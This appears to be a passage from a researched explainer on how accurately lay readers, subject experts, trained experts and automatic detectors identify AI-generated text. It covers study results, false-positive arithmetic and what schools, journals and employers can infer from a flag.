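People who study language models also count as expert readers here. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) tested 19 of them, ranging from final-year undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers. All worked on language technology and judged texts in their native language. The study did not use a skill test to select them. Their average accuracy was 87.6% across 16 datasets in nine languages.

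The 87.6% average comes mostly from paired tests, which are easier than judging single texts. If every test had been paired, it would correspond to about 79% on single texts. Readers saw only two sets of texts one at a time. Accuracy was 50.1% on 900 Arabic dialect tweets, no better than guessing, and 80.0% on 300 Russian academic summaries. Even in a paired test, the reader who compared Vietnamese Wikipedia passages got 50.7%, which the researchers attributed to the large amount of Wikipedia text in models' training data.

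The Chinese student essays are better evidence of skill. Readers saw two essays at a time and had to judge each one separately, because either, both or neither could be AI-generated. With four possible answers, guessing would score 25%. Three readers averaged 97%.

Wang and colleagues report accuracy for 21 combinations of text and test, but 16 of these had only one reader. The only English result, 99.8% on 400 pairs of peer reviews, comes from one undergraduate. In about half of the tests, readers had seen a few examples beforehand. Some of the cues were also superficial and easy to remove. The AI texts often contained bullet points and formatting symbols, while the human texts were plain, possibly because of how the researchers collected them.

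The readers then wrote new prompts telling the models to avoid the faults they had noticed. The same people took the same kinds of test on the resulting texts for 13 of the datasets, and their average accuracy was 72.5%. The models still struggled to vary the length and structure of their texts and to include convincing cultural detail.

### Why do the studies disagree?

In an early version of *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), Milička and colleagues call the studies in this field "incomparable in almost every aspect" and conclude that we can only guess why the results differ. But some guesses are better supported than others, and round 1 of the panel study is especially useful because lay readers and experts judged the same articles under the same conditions.

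Experts may need longer texts to recognise AI writing, but length alone doesn't help readers who don't know what to look for. The AI articles in that round averaged about 625 words, far more than the short passages that Clark and colleagues and Jakesch and colleagues used, yet lay readers given the full articles did no better than crowdworkers reading a paragraph. The failure on Arabic tweets suggests that experts do need more text, although the mixture of dialects probably made the tweets harder to judge as well. A proper test would show the same experts both short extracts and full articles, which none of these studies did.

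Careful reading isn't enough either. Everyone in round 1 received the same pay and had to justify every verdict in writing. Inattention probably lowers some scores in online studies, since Loth and colleagues found that accuracy declined after about 30 items and that tired participants increasingly answered "fake". But their participants judged about two texts each on average, so fatigue can't explain the near-chance result.

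The type of text affects even lay readers' accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Chein, Martinez and Barone in which 203 people recruited online judged text from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. They were right 57% of the time on news and 78% on social media comments, presumably because a chatbot's careful prose stands out more among comments than among news reports.

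Selecting the judges made a large difference. A study that keeps only people who score 90% will report high scores at first, but most of the five selected judges stayed accurate in rounds 2 to 5. Averages for lay readers can hide a few excellent judges, so both kinds of study can be right.

Their texts also came from different kinds of model, which may help explain the different results. The early studies used models that continued a given text or imitated real profiles, while the experts judged text from chatbots, which have a recognisable style unless someone tells them to write differently. The results with humanised articles and rewritten prompts support this explanation, because accuracy was lower when the models had instructions to avoid their usual style. Nobody seems to have tested today's expert readers on the old GPT-3 stories or the imitation profiles.

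Outside the laboratory, many people who use AI don't try to hide it. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters independently looked for AI-generated answers to an online survey. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.72, far higher than among Clark and colleagues' readers of GPT-3 text. The paper attributes the raters' success mainly to respondents not trying to evade detection.

### Newer models and imitated authors

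There seems to be no published test of a comparable panel on newer models, so the near-perfect result covers only GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro. Newer models still have a style that software can recognise. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could identify the source of stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. This shows that the companies' models still write differently from one another, but not that a person would notice the differences.

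Specific cues don't stay reliable for long. In the panel study, experts associated dashes with human writers. Within a year or so, many readers took them as a sign of AI, and then, according to *StoryScope* (2026), GPT-5.4 began to use far fewer em dashes. Narrative choices may be a more durable cue. The same paper finds that software can use them to separate AI stories from human ones, even after editing has removed differences in style. An expert who judges originality may therefore have an advantage over one who memorises word lists, though this is untested.

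Text from a model fine-tuned on one author's books is a harder test than any in the panel study. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o separately for each of 30 living authors, at a median cost of $81 per author. Pangram, a commercial automatic detector, flagged 97% of imitations by ordinary chatbots but only 3% of those by the fine-tuned models. The researchers also asked 28 writers, nearly all from postgraduate creative writing programmes, to compare the AI passages with imitations by their peers, without telling them which were which. The writers strongly preferred their peers' passages to those by ordinary chatbots, but preferred the fine-tuned models' passages to their peers'.

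In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked writers with literary training to choose the better passage, not to guess which one was AI-generated, so the writers' preferences don't measure how well they could have told the two apart. Literary training is also different from experience of editing AI text. But when the researchers interviewed 21 of the writers after revealing the results, many said they could no longer confidently distinguish high-quality AI writing from human writing.

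## How far can schools, journals and employers rely on human review?

Human review can help schools, journals and employers decide which documents deserve a closer look, but one reader's verdict is rarely reliable enough to justify a penalty. Professionals who know their field well are usually little better than the public at detecting AI text. Readers skilled at spotting AI text are far more accurate, but when most people submit their own work, even these readers' low error rate leads to many false accusations.

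### Does knowing the subject help?

*Confidence without consensus?* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, 2026) found that eight urologists could not reliably tell AI-generated abstracts of urology studies from the originals. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a new abstract for each of 15 published studies, working from the text of the paper. The urologists then judged these 45 abstracts and the 15 originals. They recognised 49.3% of the AI abstracts and 62.4% of the human ones, so they wrongly flagged more than a third of the human abstracts. Overall they were right about 53% of the time. Answering "AI" every time would have scored 75%, because three-quarters of the abstracts were AI-generated.

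The urologists caught 57% of GPT-5.5's abstracts but only 40% of Claude's. They judged Claude's abstracts to be human almost as often as the real ones. Those who felt confident were no more likely to be right. The urologists also agreed with one another no more than expected by chance, so a journal that asked a second urologist about a suspicious abstract would learn very little.

In Fiedler and Döpke's *Do humans identify AI-generated text better than machines?* (2025), German lecturers in engineering, economics and social sciences read excerpts of 200 to 300 words. They recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones, slightly better than the urologists. Fewer than 20% of them correctly classified the AI texts written at a professional level. Advice on what to look for may help some academics. In *DEDICAITE*, scholars from outside the humanities were right 75% of the time with instructions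 and 59% without, though this result comes from one subgroup and needs to be replicated.

Professionals scored much higher in two studies, though this may not be because of their professional knowledge. In Bulla, Scocco and colleagues' *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions* (2025), two retina specialists judged answers to patients' questions from a Brazilian YouTube channel. They recognised 96.3% of the answers by other specialists and 70% of those by chatbots, for an overall accuracy of 83.1%. But they could have used cues that required no knowledge of retinas. The specialists' answers had a median length of 47 words, while three of the four chatbots had medians above 150. Judging by the spread of lengths, labelling every answer over 70 words as AI-generated would have been right for at least three-quarters of the specialists' answers and at least three-quarters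 of each chatbot's. There were also cues in the content, such as a human answer that ended by asking the viewer to share the channel's videos.

The other exception, the two raters of physical therapy applications who scored 97% and 99%, is harder to explain. In *Human or Machine?*, Goodman, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave them 50 real personal statements and 50 written by Google's Gemini. The raters' kappa of 0.92 implies that they disagreed on about four statements. They also made four mistakes in total, so they apparently never misjudged the same statement. The AI statements all came from one model and may have resembled each other enough for the raters to learn the pattern as they went along, whereas an admissions office would receive text from many models and prompts.

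The 17 medical school application readers who scored 56% were also judging personal statements. According to *Death of the personal statement* (2026), they gave the AI essays a higher average rating than the human ones (5.02 against 4.67), and were more likely to think a person had written an essay if they had rated it highly. Readers who do this will tend to suspect honest applicants who write badly. Results for similar readers range from 56% to 99%, so an institution can't know how well its own staff can spot AI text unless it tests them.

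### What a flag is worth

Suppose that a university receives 1,000 essays and AI wrote 100 of them. Before acting on a flag, the university needs to know how likely the flag is to be right. If p is the proportion of essays that are AI-generated, then

share of flags that are right = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

The table applies this formula to judges from several studies. The figures for lay readers, single experts and the panel come from Russell and colleagues. The single expert's rates, 86.9% and 5.6%, are the averages for their five experts over all rounds.

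| Judge | AI essays flagged (of 100) | Human essays flagged (of 900) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay reader | 57 | 465 | 11% |
| Urologist | 49 | 338 | 13% |
| German lecturer | 57 | 324 | 15% |
| One expert | 87 | 50 | 63% |
| Panel of five experts, if its FPR is 2% | 99 | 18 | 85% |

A lay reader's flag adds almost nothing to the 10% chance that an essay picked at random is AI-generated. The expert's flag is real evidence, but 50 of the 137 students flagged would be innocent. The university's choice of expert also matters, because at the rates each achieved over the whole study, a flag from Annotator 5 would be right about 89% of the time and one from Annotator 2 only 45%.

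The panel labeled none of the 150 human articles as AI-generated, but its false positive rate may still be above zero. A panel with a 2% rate would get through 150 human articles without a mistake about 5% of the time (0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). The data therefore can't rule out rates up to about 2%, at which the panel would falsely accuse about 18 of the 900 honest students. The human articles were all professionally edited American journalism, so the rate for student essays could be different.

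Flags are less reliable where AI use is rare. If only ten of the 1,000 essays were AI-generated, a single expert's flag would be right about 14% of the time, and the panel's might be right only a third of the time. Repeated checks also increase each student's risk of a false flag. At a false positive rate of 5.6%, a student who submits 20 honest essays has a 68% chance of being falsely flagged at least once, if the mistakes are independent. They may well not be, because a student whose natural style resembles a chatbot's could be flagged repeatedly, and those flags would look like mounting evidence.

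A second expert helps if the two judge separately. If their mistakes are independent, both would flag about 76 of the AI essays and three of the human ones, so a double flag would be right 96% of the time. But requiring both flags would miss about a quarter of the AI essays. The 96% estimate is also optimistic, because the experts' false positives often came from words such as "crucial" that several of them associated with AI.

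In the original example, a university that treated one expert's flag as proof of misconduct would be wrong in more than a third of cases. The flag is a good enough reason to ask the student about the essay or look at earlier drafts. A journal can likewise ask an author how a manuscript was written. An editor can also reject a manuscript for being vague or repetitive without knowing whether AI wrote it.

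### Readers who aren't looking for AI

These calculations assume that readers are as alert as the judges in an experiment, but people reading in everyday life rarely seem to consider that AI might have written a text. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a friend's thank-you note, a nanny's job application, a data analyst's cover letter or feedback on a project. ChatGPT had written all the emails, but the researchers told one group that Alex had written the message and another that AI had. They told a third group that it could be either, and a fourth nothing about how it was written.

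Participants rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and intelligence, which the researchers combined into a standardised score. The average was 0.39 when participants believed that Alex had written the email and −0.94 when they believed that AI had. With no information, it was 0.43, so people judged Alex as if there were no chance of AI use. Those who knew that it could be either gave an average of 0.13. If they were weighing the two possibilities by their probabilities, their implied estimate of the chance that AI wrote the email was

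(0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 0.19.

The figure for the cover letter was 14%, the lowest of the four. Yet 46% of the participants had used a chatbot in the previous two weeks to write or edit a message.

Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* that a second experiment with 654 people gave the same result seven months later. People who often sent AI-written messages were no more suspicious than others. The scenarios were hypothetical, and a recruiter with a real vacancy may be more careful. But an employer can't assume that staff who use AI themselves will think to look for AI-written applications, and skill at spotting AI text is of little use if they don't.

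Some readers suspect AI without being prompted. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) examined 863 critical reviews of Amazon bestsellers and found that reviewers suspected AI had written the book in only 4.4% of them. The figure was 35.1% (13 of 37 reviews) for books about generative AI, but never above 6% in the other seven categories. The subject may have made readers think of AI, or AI-written books may be more common in that category. Dibia measured only suspicion and didn't establish who wrote the books.

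Some reviewers used "AI-generated" as little more than an insult for shallow or formulaic writing. Others pointed to evidence that someone else could check, such as chatbot replies left in the text or an author who didn't seem to exist. An editor handling a complaint can investigate that kind of evidence without being able to recognize AI prose.

### Text that is only partly AI-generated

Most detection experiments use texts written entirely by a person or entirely by a model, but authors can also ask AI to correct their grammar or turn their notes into paragraphs. Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans*, tested whether readers could tell these uses apart. They took the introductions of 30 articles about healthcare simulation, all published before ChatGPT existed, and had GPT-4o make four other versions of each: a light edit, a heavy edit, a version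 written from a bullet-point summary, and one written from the title alone.

Five researchers and educators in the field each read one version of every introduction and chose among the five possible origins. They were right 19% of the time, about the same as the 20% expected from guessing. They did best on heavily edited text, at 30%, and worst on text written from the title alone, at 10%. Of the 18 times they judged a purely human introduction to be either entirely human or entirely AI-generated, they chose AI 13 times. They took 10 of 13 fully AI-generated introductions for entirely human ones. With only 31 verdicts from five people, this may partly be bad luck, but the pattern resembles that of the Czech participants who could evidently tell human and AI text apart but had swapped the labels.

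Software did much better at ordering the versions, but its scores differed little between some very different uses of AI. ZeroGPT, a free automatic detector, gave an average AI score of 90% to versions written from bullet points, where a person had supplied the content, and 93% to those written from titles, where the model had made it up. Cheng and colleagues regard light editing as more acceptable than generating new text, yet ZeroGPT also gave the lightly edited versions an average score of 20%, compared with 6.5% for the untouched originals. A school that allows proofreading with AI but forbids AI-written essays can't rely on a reader's impression or a detector's score to establish how a student used it.

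### Time, cost and automatic detectors

Expert review is also slow. Russell and colleagues estimate that each reader judged eight to 12 articles an hour, including the time to write explanations. They spent about $4,900 on 1,740 judgments, or $2.82 each. At those rates, having five experts read all 1,000 essays in the earlier example would take 417 to 625 hours in total and cost about $14,000. If one expert read everything and the other four read only the 137 essays that the first one flagged, the cost would fall to about $4,400, but the other four would never see the AI-generated essays that the first one missed.

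Automatic detectors can process the same texts far faster, and the best are about as accurate as the panel. Russell and colleagues ran several on their 300 articles. The table also includes GPT-4o, which they prompted to detect AI text using the experts' guidebook.

| Judge | AI articles caught | Humanised articles caught | Human articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of five experts | 99.3% | 100% | 0% |
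| One expert, on average | 86.9% | 74.0% | 5.6% |
| Pangram | 98.0% | 90.0% | 2.0% |
| GPTZero | 85.3% | 46.7% | 0.7% |
| Binoculars | 66.7% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o with the guidebook | 78.0% | 3.3% | 10.7% |

Pangram beat the average expert on every measure. It wrongly flagged three of the 150 human articles and the panel flagged none, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Even with expert advice, GPT-4o wrongly flagged about one human article in ten and missed nearly all the humanised AI articles. That is a reason for teachers to be wary of pasting an essay into a chatbot and asking whether AI wrote it.

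Whoever runs a detector can also adjust its threshold, the score at which it flags a text as AI-generated. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose that institutions first choose the highest false positive rate they will accept, which they call a policy cap, and then compare how much AI text each detector catches within that limit. They tested four detectors on 1,992 passages, including news, reviews and résumés. Only Pangram could meet a cap of 0.5% and still catch AI text reliably. With 900 human-written essays, that cap would allow four or five false flags.

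Showing that a human reader meets the same standard would be hard. The reader would have to judge about 600 human texts without a mistake to establish with 95% confidence that the false positive rate was below 0.5%. At the experts' speed, that would take 50 to 75 hours, and the result would be weak evidence of how well the reader would do with the next generation of models. Detectors also need retesting. University of Kentucky guidance notes that their effectiveness varies widely and changes as new AI tools come out.

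Detectors are less reliable when a model is asked to imitate a particular writer. In a 2026 test, the research organisation Epoch AI gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five passages by a real author and asked them for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. All three caught at least 99% of the texts that the models wrote from a simple prompt. The detectors did worst on scientific writing, where they missed between 24% and 29% of imitations, so the overall figures understate the problem for journals. Students could try the same method by giving a model five of their old essays.

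The choice of AI detector matters. In a test on 495 passages by human authors, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-generated, while Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19, 16 of them fiction. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that other detectors in the same test failed on every text.

### Acting on a suspicion

An institution might require a flag from both an expert and a detector before acting. This protects honest students better if the two make different mistakes. At the rates in the table, Pangram would wrongly flag 18 of the 900 honest essays. If the expert's mistakes were unrelated to Pangram's, the expert would also flag about one of those 18. But if both were reacting to the same stock phrases, the expert might flag most of them, and the two flags would look like independent evidence against a student who likes the word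 "delve". At the very least, the expert should read the essay before seeing the detector's score.

An expert's main advantage is being able to give reasons. Russell and colleagues suggest that someone accusing a student of plagiarism may want to point to particular features of the text, which a score alone doesn't identify. Reasons also give the student something to answer. But the experts wrote a paragraph of explanation even when they were wrong, so having reasons doesn't make a verdict correct. Velasquez and Teston (2026) found in *It's giving AI* that 76 readers judged authorship by a "felt sense", which they put into words when prompted. An explanation may therefore be an attempt to justify an impression the reader already had.

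Andras Molnar told Dolan that colleges face a growing number of high-profile lawsuits over students who failed a course or were expelled because of suspected AI use. He thinks some instructors have become overzealous and see AI in writing that may be entirely human.

Literary organisations have faced the same problem with software. In 2026 the AI detector Pangram flagged a story that the magazine *Granta* had published from a Commonwealth Foundation prize. According to the Authors Guild's *Can AI detectors be trusted*, both organisations stood by the story and noted that detectors are imperfect, though the foundation said it was reviewing its selection process. The guild, which represents American writers, warns that an author can lose a contract and a reputation over a false accusation. Some authors have told the guild that they now change their style to avoid sounding like AI.

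Institutions can sometimes make authorship matter less. Ramos argues that admissions committees should value a personal statement only for its verifiable information about what an applicant has done. Polished prose was a poor sign of suitability even before chatbots, because some applicants could pay for professional editing. A committee that does this still has to check the facts, but it no longer has to guess who wrote the statement. A school can't do the same with an essay meant to show how well a student writes.
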